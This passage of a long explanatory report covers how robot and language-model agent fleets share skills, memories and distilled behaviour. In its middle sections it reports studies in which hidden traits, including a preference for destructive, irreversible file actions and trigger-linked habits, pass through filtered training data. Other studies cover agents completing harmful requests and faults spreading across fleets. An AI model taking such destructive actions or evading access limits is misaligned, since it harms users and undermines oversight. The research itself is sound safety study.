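### Sharing small modules

*Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes SKILL, a method developed at the University of Southern California that avoids averaging. Every agent has an identical base network, which never changes and turns an image into 2,048 numbers. For each new task, the agent trains a small module that turns these numbers into an answer, such as the species of a flower.

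The agent then sends the module and a summary of the task's images directly to all the others, which store both. When a new image arrives, they use the summaries to decide which task it belongs to and load the matching module. New modules don't alter old ones, and the modules' hidden units don't need to be aligned because all the modules use the same base.

Ge and colleagues tested SKILL on 102 image classification tasks with 5,033 categories and about two million training images. An agent sent between 0.8 and 1.8 MB per task, roughly 50 to 110 times less than the 91.6 MB needed for the full network. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school at the University of Southern California, 102 agents that each learn one task finish 101.5 times faster than a single agent learning them all. Ge and colleagues calculated the speed-up from the number of arithmetic operations and an assumed overhead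 per transmitted byte, so a slow network could reduce it.

Accuracy across all the tasks was between 67% and 72%, depending on the version, while the best earlier method reached 56%. The main weakness was choosing the module. After 102 tasks, the better of two selection methods matched 87% of images to the right task. That method also required agents to send five training images from every category, which gives up some of the privacy that sharing parameters is meant to provide.

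Ge and colleagues tested only image recognition, with no moving robots, although USC Viterbi describes the agents as robots that teach one another. Choosing the wrong module has milder consequences in image recognition, where it produces a wrong label, than in a robot, which might start pouring from a bottle it should have put on a shelf. A fault in the common base could also cause every agent to fail in the same way.

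### Learning from another model's outputs

Unlike averaging, *distillation* works between networks with different structures, because a student network learns only to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. Engineers can use it to transfer a large model's skills to a smaller one that runs on the robot itself.

Let T(a | x) be the probability that the teacher chooses action a after observing x, and let S(a | x) be the student's probability for the same action. A common measure of the student's error, or *loss*, is

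L(x) = Σ T(a | x) ln [T(a | x) / S(a | x)]

where the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7 to grasping a mug, 0.2 to waiting and 0.1 to pushing it, while the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.085. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average loss over many observations, and the loss is zero when the probabilities match.

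*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) calls training on the teacher's probabilities *soft* distillation. In *hard* distillation, the student sees only the outputs the teacher produced, much as in behavioural cloning with a machine as the demonstrator. Soft distillation conveys more from each observation, including that waiting was the teacher's next most likely choice. In both cases, the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

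### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing bad examples from the teacher's outputs before the student trains on them may not stop the student from picking up the teacher's faults. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass to the student even when the remaining data have no visible connection to it. They called this *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a language model to love cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers in the right format. They then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats.

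A much simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a single parameter w affects both a model's choice of numbers and its liking for cats. It starts at 0 in both teacher and student, and the instruction has the same effect on the teacher as raising w to 1. The student can match the teacher's numbers by raising its own w to 1, which also makes it like cats. In a model with a different base, the parameter that affects the numbers may not affect its liking for cats.

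*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for real networks, in which the student learns a *steering vector*, a shift in the network's internal activity that reproduces the teacher's bias. This would explain why the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says the effect does not occur between models with different origins, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits did pass between different models when the training questions covered many subjects.

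### When the effect disappears

In openly available models, Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect with more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but found it fragile. It depended on the *rank* of the LoRA training, which sets how many parameters the student can adjust. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank. The effect weakened at very high ranks and vanished when the student could change all its parameters. In terms of the simplified model, a student with more adjustable parameters can match the numbers without changing w.

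The transfer also depended on giving the student similar instructions in training and testing. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the standard opening instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% when researchers removed it. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

The results also vary between models. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports one in a Llama model. Adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student made the effect 1.3 times as strong in that model and 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma.

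More complex abilities can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated data from a teacher that had learned the skill. Students remained less capable than their teachers, however.

### From preferences to actions

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found a similar effect with destructive actions rather than a harmless fondness for cats. They worked with language-model agents that manage files and accounts. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as reading a file. They filtered out every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it, and trained a student from the same base model on the rest.

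Dang and colleagues then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. The researchers also trained another teacher in the same format to prefer reversible actions. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, so some of the increase came from the training format.

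In a simulated environment that carried out the agents' commands, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the comparison student. Explicit prohibitions still worked in most cases.

It is unclear how the habit passed. The filter had removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so which tasks remained may have carried information. But the effect persisted in larger models, where the filter kept most of the data. Dang and colleagues also had a language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and the effect did not shrink.

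The base model mattered less here than in most of the earlier work. When a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, the student's first choices were destructive 25.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, although one of the three runs fell below 16.2%. Students did not pick up the teacher's habit of destroying things only after a trigger phrase at all, perhaps because the teacher had learned it weakly.

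### Whether it happens in robots

No published study appears to have tested subliminal learning in robot policies. The closest work concerns vision-language models, from which engineers build many robot policies. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a teacher with a visual preference produces numbers in response to unrelated images, and a student trains on those images and numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, a student trained on number sequences from a cat-loving teacher became part of an image generator, which then drew cats more often. The increase was similar when the teacher hated cats. If the same held for robot actions, a student might inherit a teacher's focus on force but not its preference for using more or less force.

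Robot fleets often meet the conditions that favour the effect in language models. Their policies tend to share a base model, engineers use LoRA to keep updates small, and methods such as FERT train new policies on episodes recorded by earlier ones. But robot policies usually produce continuous movements instead of words, and a working robot's cameras rarely record the same scene twice. This might weaken the effect, which depends heavily on context.

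Researchers could test this by training one arm to grip too hard, recording it only while it pushes blocks with an open hand, and training a second arm from the same base model on those recordings. If the second arm then gripped harder than one trained on recordings of an ordinary arm pushing blocks, the habit would have passed through recordings in which no robot gripped anything.

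## Written skills and shared memory

An agent built on a language model can learn a skill without any change to its parameters. It writes down what worked, and its software saves the text where other agents can find it. When another agent faces a similar task, the software retrieves the text and adds it to the model's instructions. Cindy and Aandy used the same channel, but language-model agents can work out the lesson without a human instructor. A *skill library* is a shared store of such instructions or code. Many agents also keep a *memory* of their past attempts, sometimes with the lessons they drew from them.

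### How ASPIRE turns a failure into a skill

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling robots from NVIDIA and four American universities. A coordinating agent gives each task to a separate agent, which writes a Python program to control the robot, using ready-made functions for recognising objects, planning routes, grasping and moving. The agents share only a skill library, not their conversations or recordings.

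In one simulated task, a robot had to drive up to a radio on a table and pick it up, but it repeatedly failed to approach the radio. If the agent had learned only that the attempt failed, it could not have known whether the problem lay in the camera, the route planner or the gripper. ASPIRE therefore keeps a *trace*, a record of every function call with its inputs, its result and camera images from just before and after. The trace showed that the robot had located the radio correctly, but that the function for driving to it kept returning a planning error. The agent then discovered that its program had chosen a destination within about 20 cm of the table's edge. The planner rejected this destination because it was inside the safety margin around obstacles.

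The agent rewrote the program to try destinations on other sides of the radio, look at it again from a side the robot could reach, and then grasp it. This worked, and the agent proposed a skill based on the repair. The skill describes a symptom (repeated planning errors near an obstacle) and a remedy (try other directions of approach) rather than a program for picking up radios, so it could also help a robot reach a cup on a shelf.

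A proposed skill has to pass a check before it enters the library:

1. The agent reports the failure, the repair and the part that might be useful in other tasks.
2. A fresh agent receives the proposal and attempts the original task in several arrangements of the scene.
3. The fresh agent marks each entry in the proposal as sound, defective or untested.
4. The coordinator confirms that the skill uses only permitted functions, and admits it only if the fresh agent reproduced the success.

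The fresh agent matters because the first one may have succeeded by relying on something from its long debugging session that it didn't write down. The published descriptions of AGIBOT's fleets don't mention any such test for new policies.

If repairs stop helping, ASPIRE writes several different programs, runs them all, and bases the next set on the best three and their remaining failures. On 60 short simulated tasks, programs written without traces or this wider search succeeded 14% of the time. Adding traces and repairs raised the success rate to 62%, and adding the search raised it to 72%. An earlier system, CaP-Agent0, reached 18%.

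### What the library adds in simulation

Those results mostly measure debugging. For a clearer test of the library, Lu and colleagues collected skills from up to 90 shorter tasks, then had ASPIRE write programs for 20 longer ones it had not seen, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. ASPIRE wrote one program per task, without debugging or retries, and the researchers ran each program in 50 arrangements of the scene.

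| Tasks that contributed skills | Success on the 20 unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 21.5 |
| 90 | 30.5 |

CaP-Agent0 scored 3.8%, although it could write a new program for each arrangement and retry. Lu and colleagues emphasise this comparison, 31% against 4%. The table's first row is better evidence for the value of sharing, because ASPIRE with an empty library differs from ASPIRE with a full one only in the skills it can retrieve.

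The benefit was uneven. The researchers had moved the objects in ten of the tasks, and all the successes among those ten came from three tasks. Success rates also sometimes fell as the skill library grew. In one task involving a stove and a coffee pot, the rate fell from 68% to 26% as the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90. Lu and colleagues warn that a stale or misleading skill can hurt performance on a new task, which may have happened here. But each of these figures depends on a single program, and ASPIRE can write very different programs for the same task. In three runs, its programs for opening a drawer succeeded 0%, 100% and 0% of the time.

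The 31% came from Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. ASPIRE reached 97.9% on the same long tasks with the newer Opus 5.5, but the two figures are not comparable because the agents using Opus 5.5 had already debugged their programs on each task in other arrangements of the scene. With debugging, Opus 4.6 reached 47.6%.

Stronger models also seem to need the library less. On ten shorter tasks, Opus 5.5 started with an empty library and still succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for Opus 4.6. Shared skills can hardly raise a rate that high, though they may reduce the work needed to reach it.

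### From a simulated arm to a physical robot

Lu and colleagues also tested whether skills learned in simulation would help with a physical robot. They chose three skills that ASPIRE had learned with a simulated Franka arm and gave them to an agent programming a YAM station, which has two arms of a different design and its own cameras and control functions. The agent still had to write and debug a program on the physical robot. The researchers compared the effort with and without each skill by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

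| Task on the physical robot | Success without the skill | Success with the skill | Tokens without the skill (millions) | Tokens with the skill (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.65 | 5.11 |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.94 | 6.58 |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.92 | 81.67 |

The token counts run up to the first successful program. Without the skill, the agent never wrote a successful program for the drawer, so that count is the number of tokens it had used when its budget ran out.

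This approach to the correspondence problem differs from those of C-LEARN and kinematic intelligence. The skill describes a way of handling the drawer, and the receiving agent finds suitable movements for its own arms by trial and error. That takes time on the physical robot, but nobody has to work out in advance how the two bodies correspond.

The results are promising, especially for the can and the drawer, but they cover only three tasks. The researchers also picked the skill that matched each task, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would find the right one in a large library. Each set of 20 trials appears to have tested a single program, so some of the difference could come from luck in which program the agent wrote.

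In another physical test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model used the YAM robot to solve a Rubik's Cube and wrote down skills as it went, but no second robot received those skills. The average time for each completed turn of a face fell from about 17 minutes in the first episode to about 3 minutes in the third. The saved skills may not explain all of this improvement, because the three episodes were part of one continuous session and the model still had its earlier experience in its context.

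### What the admission check can miss

ASPIRE checks each skill once, on the task that produced it. As the library grows, an old skill may conflict with a new one or stop working after the robot is changed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the general danger that an agent may replay a procedure it learned from one success in a situation where the procedure no longer fits. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ASPIRE needs repeated checks and a way to remove skills that have become useless.

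Like the success labels used by robot fleets, the check establishes that a skill works, but not that it works gently or safely. In one simulated task, a robot had to push a plate to a stove, but a bowl and a box were in the way. The program written with Opus 5.5 shoved them aside first and succeeded in 84% of trials. In a real kitchen, the bowl might have held hot soup. Lu and colleagues don't say that this strategy entered the library, but a fresh agent could have reproduced its success and so approved it.

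Restricting programs to permitted functions prevents some dangerous behaviour, such as sending unchecked commands straight to the motors. But a program can still use a permitted function to move an arm through a space where someone is standing. Lu and colleagues don't report testing the check against malicious skills.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

Many agents have no admission check and simply save their attempts. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied what happens when such an agent uses its own past attempts as examples. Typically, software converts each task into a list of numbers, compares it with the stored tasks, and retrieves the closest ones along with what the agent did. A common measure of closeness for two lists u and v is their cosine similarity:

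similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths when they are treated as arrows. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, where 1 means the arrows point the same way. "Put the full mug on the shelf" and "put the empty mug on the shelf" would probably score very high, even though only the full mug can spill.

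Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this *experience-following*. It helps when the old output was right, but the agent also tends to repeat old errors. If the software saves the new attempt after such a repeat, the store contains two bad examples.

The study compared four rules for what to save. One agent wrote code to answer questions about medical records, another predicted a car's path from recorded traffic data, and a third identified attacks on a computer network. The table gives each agent's success rate or accuracy.

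| Rule for adding attempts | Medical records (%) | Driving (%) | Network attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents performed worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of them. The best rule for choosing what to save requires knowing the correct answer, which the researchers used as a substitute for a careful human reviewer. A language model was a good enough judge for medical records, but the driving agent performed worse with the examples the model approved than with its initial examples alone.

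To find out whether stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved. When the agent saved everything, or everything a language model approved, the performance gap between the two versions widened as the agent worked through more tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that old errors were producing new ones.

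Each agent in the study used only its own memory. If agents shared a memory, a single bad record could reach every agent with a similar task. The copies those agents saved would make the next agent more likely to retrieve the error too.

### Preferences that pass through memory

A memory can also pass on a preference without containing any outright mistake. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) studied a biased *evaluator*, a program that scores an agent's answers. One agent wrote four answers to each question, and the evaluator, which favored long answers, chose one to save. A second agent, which was not rewarded for length, then answered new questions with access to the saved answers.

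Liu compared this agent's answers with those it gave when it used an unbiased memory, measuring the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores. For two lists of equal size, this means sorting both, pairing the entries in order and averaging the differences. For example, the lists 2, 4, 6 and 5, 7, 9 are 3 apart.

With the model DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18. It fell to 2.03 when a language model first merged and summarised the saved answers, perhaps because summaries are shorter. The memory had a measurable effect even when only 20% of its answers came from the biased evaluator. These distances are hard to interpret, though, because Liu defines the scores as lying between 0 and 1, so the distance should never exceed 1.

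The effect was also zero in two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the Sonnet result comes from a single exploratory run. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not pass to the second agent in any of 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract still gives a positive figure for this preference, but that figure comes from one early run that Liu could not replicate.

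The evidence is limited to one preference in one model, on a small set of questions. Liu also tested only one transfer. Contagion in the full sense would require the second agent to pass the preference to a third.

### When many agents write to one store

A shared memory can fail even if every agent writes accurate entries. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, identify four ways this can happen. Their examples come from office software, but each has a plausible counterpart in a robot fleet:

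| Failure | Example from office software | Possible counterpart in a robot fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | A customer-support agent retrieves billing notes meant for finance agents | A cleaning robot retrieves the floor plan of another customer's home |
| Stale propagation | One agent updates a shipping address, but another still uses the old one | A robot follows an old map to a ramp that workers have removed |
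| Contradiction persistence | Two incompatible preferences for the same user both remain available | Two entries give different force limits for the same box |
| Provenance collapse | A fact has no record of its writer, source or date | Nobody can tell which robot measured a force limit, or with which gripper |

Similarity search does not prevent these failures. An outdated address matches a question about the address as well as the current one does. Margalit and colleagues therefore propose that the software first find similar entries, then remove those the agent has no permission to see, resolve conflicts between older and newer entries, and label each remaining entry with its source.

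The researchers tested these ideas on MemClaw, a commercial memory service. Some of them work for the company behind it, but they report its faults as well as its successes. The service correctly traced the writers in all 50 test chains, in which facts were derived from other facts in four steps. The researchers also saw no information pass between fleets through search.

One fault let an agent bypass some of the restrictions by requesting an entry by its identifier instead of searching for it. The company fixed this during the study. Another fault came from two safeguards that interfered with each other. A filter rejected new entries that were nearly identical to old ones, and a separate program looked for contradictions among the entries that passed the filter. If an agent tried to correct "the charger is on the left" to "the charger is on the right", the filter could reject the correction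 as a duplicate. The contradiction program would then never receive it, and other agents would keep retrieving the old location.

### Whether seeing each other's work makes agents safer

Shared memory could also improve safety. An agent that sees only one step of a task may not realise that the whole task is harmful, and seeing the other agents' work could make this clear. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmful requests from a malicious user. Memory covered only the current task, and either each agent kept its history private or all agents could see every action, observation and piece of reasoning.

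The researchers divided each task among four specialist agents. In a browser, for example, one opened pages, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one clicked. In a *star* arrangement, a central agent sent instructions to the specialists. In a *mesh*, the specialists communicated directly with each other and all had access to the goal.

In each attempt, the agents either refused while planning, refused later, took some harmful steps without finishing, or completed the harmful task. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that agents based on the model GPT-4o completed, so lower numbers are safer.

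| Setting | Arrangement | Private memory (%) | Shared memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 100 tasks | Star | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| Browser, 100 tasks | Mesh | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Writing code, 160 tasks | Star | 17.5 | 23.8 |
| Writing code, 160 tasks | Mesh | 20.6 | 15.0 |
| Desktop computer, 44 tasks | Star | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Desktop computer, 44 tasks | Mesh | 13.6 | 18.2 |

Hagag and colleagues conclude that shared memory made agents safer in one of the six cases, less safe in two, and about the same in three. They attribute this to the extra information, which can help an agent recognise a harmful request but can also help it carry one out. When agents could see one another's work, refusals after the task had begun rose from 26.9% to 31.9% of tasks in the coding mesh, but fell from 31.9% to 25.0% in the coding star.

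The differences are small, so chance could explain much of the pattern. In the coding tasks, shared memory added ten harmful completions in the star and removed nine in the mesh. The increase in the desktop mesh came from only two tasks.

Differences between models support the explanation somewhat better. With shared memory, harmful completions rose from 35% to 45% for Llama 70B, which has weaker safety training, and fell from 3% to 1% for GPT-5.4. The extra context may help a model refuse if it tends to recognise harm, but help it complete the harmful task if it tends to miss it.

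Keeping memory private would also have a drawback. In the browser mesh, sharing memory raised the success rate on harmless tasks from 81.0% to 97.6% and barely changed the rate on harmful ones.

### Reading and deleting what agents write

The main safety advantage of written skills is that people can inspect them. ASPIRE's published library has an index and five skill files, divided into subjects such as grasping and locating objects. An engineer who found a dangerous instruction there could delete it, and agents that later consulted the library would no longer retrieve it. Removing a dangerous habit from a neural network usually takes more training, and it is hard to confirm that the habit has gone.

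The library is short because ASPIRE discards nearly everything that went into it. In one run on 60 tasks, even without the wider search, the agents made 12,214 simulated attempts and wrote 8.18 million tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 6 million words, which would take 400 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An engineer can read the skills but can hardly check all the evidence behind them.

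If 96 robots each proposed one 300-word skill a day, a person could read all the skills in about two hours. Reviewing the attempts behind them would take much longer. AGIBOT's 96 robots completed 9,834 episodes in a day, and reviewing those at one minute each would take 164 hours.

A reviewer who reads entries one at a time can also miss conflicts between them. A library of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs, and two skills that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, one skill might be to hold a knife by the handle, and another to hand over any object with the gripped end facing away from the person. A robot that followed both would point the blade at the person.

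Automatic deletion can reduce the number of records. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that agents had retrieved more than a set number of times if the tasks that used them as examples had poor results on average. They also deleted records that agents rarely retrieved. For the medical agent, using both rules cut the memory from 1,012 records to 248 and raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%, but this again relied on knowing the correct answers. If results are judged poorly, good examples are deleted along with bad ones. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion by past results alone lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

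Deleting a rule may not remove its effects, because agents can learn it again from records of its use. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose an agent writes the rule "push harder if the plug does not go in". Other agents follow it, and the memory keeps records of their attempts. An engineer then deletes the rule, but the records still show agents pushing hard and succeeding. An agent that later looks for lessons in those records may write the same rule again.

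Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records but not the rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves relevant records, writes temporary advice if past results suggest that advice will help, and discards it afterwards. They tested this in simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments, with three language models. Their method had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of task and model. Storing only records also did better than storing only rules in seven of the nine. With Llama 4 Scout, storing both did worse than storing only records in all three kinds of task.

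In ASPIRE, by contrast, stored skills greatly improved performance on unseen tasks. The difference may be partly due to ASPIRE's admission check, in which a fresh agent has to reproduce each success before the skill enters the library. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so they don't settle whether stored rules are a good idea in general.

Wang and colleagues found associations between old rules and later ones, which is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't prove that the old rules caused the new ones. Under their method, temporary advice can still lead to a bad action, and the record of that action stays in memory. To remove an error completely, engineers would have to find every record it influenced, which is possible only if the system logged which advice each agent was following at the time. According to Ding and colleagues' survey of 435 works, researchers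 have paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving such information than to governing it or undoing its effects.

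## How a mistake spreads through a fleet

To remove an error from a fleet, an engineer first has to know how it spread. If all the robots downloaded the same faulty policy (a common-cause failure), replacing that policy may fix the problem within minutes. If the error spread from robot to robot by contagion, a new policy may do little, because the robots may already have copied the error into their own memories and skills.

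### One fault in every robot

Suppose a fleet has N = 1,000 robots, and each has a probability p = 0.001 of running a faulty policy. On average, Np = 1 robot is faulty. The average is the same whether every robot has its own separately developed policy or they all share one. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from the average, is very different:

independent faults: √(Np(1 − p)) ≈ 1.0

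one shared fault: N√(p(1 − p)) ≈ 31.6

| | Separate policies | One shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty robots | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Chance that no robot is faulty | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more are faulty | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all are faulty | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

When robots share a policy, either all of them have a given fault or none do. Such a fleet looks flawless nearly all the time, so a record of good updates is weak evidence that the next one will be good. Even if one update in 100 were faulty, a fleet would get through 50 updates without a faulty one about 60% of the time.

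In December 2023, two driverless Waymo taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. A second human driver might well have avoided the first one's mistake, but the second taxi ran the same software as the first. Waymo later filed a recall covering 444 cars, all of which already had updated software.

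Adding robots to a fleet doesn't reduce the risk from a fault they all share. If faults are independent, the standard deviation of the faulty share of the fleet falls from 0.1 percentage points at 1,000 robots to 0.01 at 100,000. If all the robots use one shared policy, it is about 3.2 percentage points at any fleet size. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a more general version of this result for software agents that use the same AI model, showing that part of the risk remains however many agents there are. The paper is a theoretical study of finance with illustrative numbers, so it supports the logic but gives no failure rate for robots.

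Most fleets lie somewhere between the two extremes, because robots with the same policy can still have different sensors, maps and surroundings. If ρ is the correlation between any two robots' faults, the standard deviation becomes

√(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

In a fleet of 1,000 robots, a correlation of only 0.01 between the errors of any two robots makes the standard deviation of the number that err about 3.3 times what it would be if their errors were independent. Such a small correlation matters because 1,000 robots form almost half a million pairs, and each pair adds to the variance.

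Engineers could develop four policies separately and run each on 250 robots. The average number of faulty robots would still be one, but the standard deviation would fall to about 16, and a single fault could reach at most a quarter of the fleet. The chance that at least one group fails would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. Each policy would also learn from fewer robots, which could make it perform worse, given how badly AGIBOT's smallest fleets did. And if all four policies started from the same base model, they might still share its faults.

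### Faults that pass between agents

For contagion, the important number is how many others each affected agent affects in turn. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, R. In its simplest form,

R = k × q

where k is the number of peers an affected agent reaches and q is the chance that each of them adopts the fault.

Suppose an agent sends a faulty skill to five peers, and each adopts it with probability 0.1. Then R is 0.5. The first agent affects half an agent on average, which affects a quarter of an agent, and so on. The expected total, counting the first agent, is

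1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R) = 2

If the adoption probability is 0.3 instead, R is 1.5 and the sum no longer has a limit. The tenth step alone would add about 58 agents on average. A large outbreak is still not certain. The first agent has a 17% chance of affecting nobody (0.7⁵), and the chain dies out at that step or a later one about 32% of the time. Otherwise it keeps growing until too many messages go to agents that already have the fault. In a fleet of 1,000, a large outbreak would typically reach about 580 agents.

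Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, add recovery to this model by replacing k with λ/γ, where λ is the rate at which an affected agent reaches others and γ is the rate at which affected agents recover or are isolated. An agent that reaches five peers an hour and stays affected for one hour has k = 5. If an operator isolates it after half an hour, k falls to 2.5, and with q = 0.3, R drops from 1.5 to 0.75. Faster isolation can therefore prevent a large outbreak even if agents are just as easy to influence.

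The formula also separates the spread of a fault from its origin. Let p be the chance that an agent starts misbehaving on its own at one decision. Over M independent decisions, the chance of at least one such start is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

If p, the chance that an agent makes a mistake in a single decision, is one in 100,000, and 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions a day, the chance of at least one mistake in a day is 63%. Making each agent ten times more reliable would cut that to about 10% but wouldn't change R, which measures how readily a mistake spreads. Wu and colleagues conclude that engineers have to work on both p and R, since mistakes may still spread quickly through a fleet whose members rarely make them.

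### Where the simple model fails

The formula R = k × q assumes random mixing, where an affected agent is equally likely to reach any other. But robots are more likely to exchange skills with robots of their own type. Suppose 80% of a fleet's robots each adopt a fault with probability 0.1 and the other 20% with probability 0.3. The average is 0.14, so with five peers R is 0.7, which appears safe. If the more easily influenced robots exchange skills only with each other, however, R within their group is 1.5. Wu and colleagues account for such differences with a table of how many agents of each type an affected agent of each type will affect. They replace R with the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures growth from one step to the next.

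A shared store also changes k. One entry in a skill library can reach every agent that searches for it, without any agent sending it repeatedly. A bad entry then acts much like a faulty update, and agents that follow it can write new entries that spread the error further.

The other assumption is that q is constant. A robot may be more likely to adopt a behaviour after seeing ten others do it than after seeing one. Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents that defer to their peers in this way can fail together even without an outside cause. Adoption also depends on how similar the robots' models are, since a skill written by one copy of a model is likely to suit another copy. A fleet that uses one model everywhere therefore has a higher q as well as a risk of common-cause failure. A warning can also lower q by making agents more cautious.

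No study in this field has measured R for a fleet of robots that learn from each other. The evidence covers only parts of the process and comes from very different machines.

### Error cascades in 1,000 physical robots

In *Error Cascades in Collective Behavior* (2017), Gauci, Ortiz and colleagues tested how brief errors spread among Kilobots, simple robots 33 mm across that exchange infrared messages. The robots stood still in a tightly packed block. One of them, the seed, always sent the number 0. Every other robot took the lowest number it had received from an adjacent robot in the past two seconds, added one, and sent the result. Each robot's number should therefore equal its distance from the seed, counted in steps from robot to robot. Other programs use such numbers to work out a robot's position or to find the shortest path for a message.

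The effect of an error depended on whether it made a robot's number too high or too low. Suppose a robot's correct number is 10, because its nearest neighbours on the seed's side send 9. If it misses all their messages, it may compute 11. This error rarely spreads, because robots farther out usually receive a correct 10 from another robot and ignore the higher number.

Now suppose the robot misjudges a distance and accepts an 8 from a robot that isn't adjacent to it. It computes 9 instead of 10. The robots beyond it receive the 9, which is lower than every correct 10, so they compute 10 instead of 11. Each of them follows the rule correctly but still passes the error on. Corrupted messages and timing bugs can have the same effect. The robots' two-second cycles were also out of step, so one wrong cycle could make two cycles wrong in the next robot and, in the worst case, three in the one after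 that.

Gauci and colleagues ran five trials at each of five group sizes:

| Robots | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | Stable numbers |
| 100 | Errors spread outward, but the robots recovered between cascades |
| 256 and 504 | Cascades began to overlap |
| 1,001 | The group never settled, and robots far from the seed did worst |

The number of robots that can mislead a given robot grows roughly with the square of its distance from the seed. If every robot made an error of its own in 0.1% of cycles, a robot that ten others can mislead would face a new error in about 1% of cycles, compared with 33% for a robot that 400 others can mislead. Gauci and colleagues found that in a large group, making each robot more reliable does little to reduce the overall error rate.

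The comparison is limited because these robots were coordinating, not learning. A Kilobot recalculates its number every two seconds, so an error disappears once the bad messages stop, whereas a robot that has learned a bad grip keeps it.

Two findings probably do carry over. A test with ten robots can miss a failure that happens constantly with 1,000, and a rule that always prefers the most extreme report lets one false report override any number of correct ones. A fleet that copied whichever policy had the highest reported success rate would have the same weakness, because it could end up copying the policy of a robot that mislabelled its failures as successes.

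### Agents that continue someone else's bad work

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent studied the adoption step in language-model agents. They built 20 simulated tasks in areas such as customer refunds, medical email and software releases. In each task, an agent could inspect the records, take one harmful action or complete a safe alternative. A log outside the agent's control recorded what it did.

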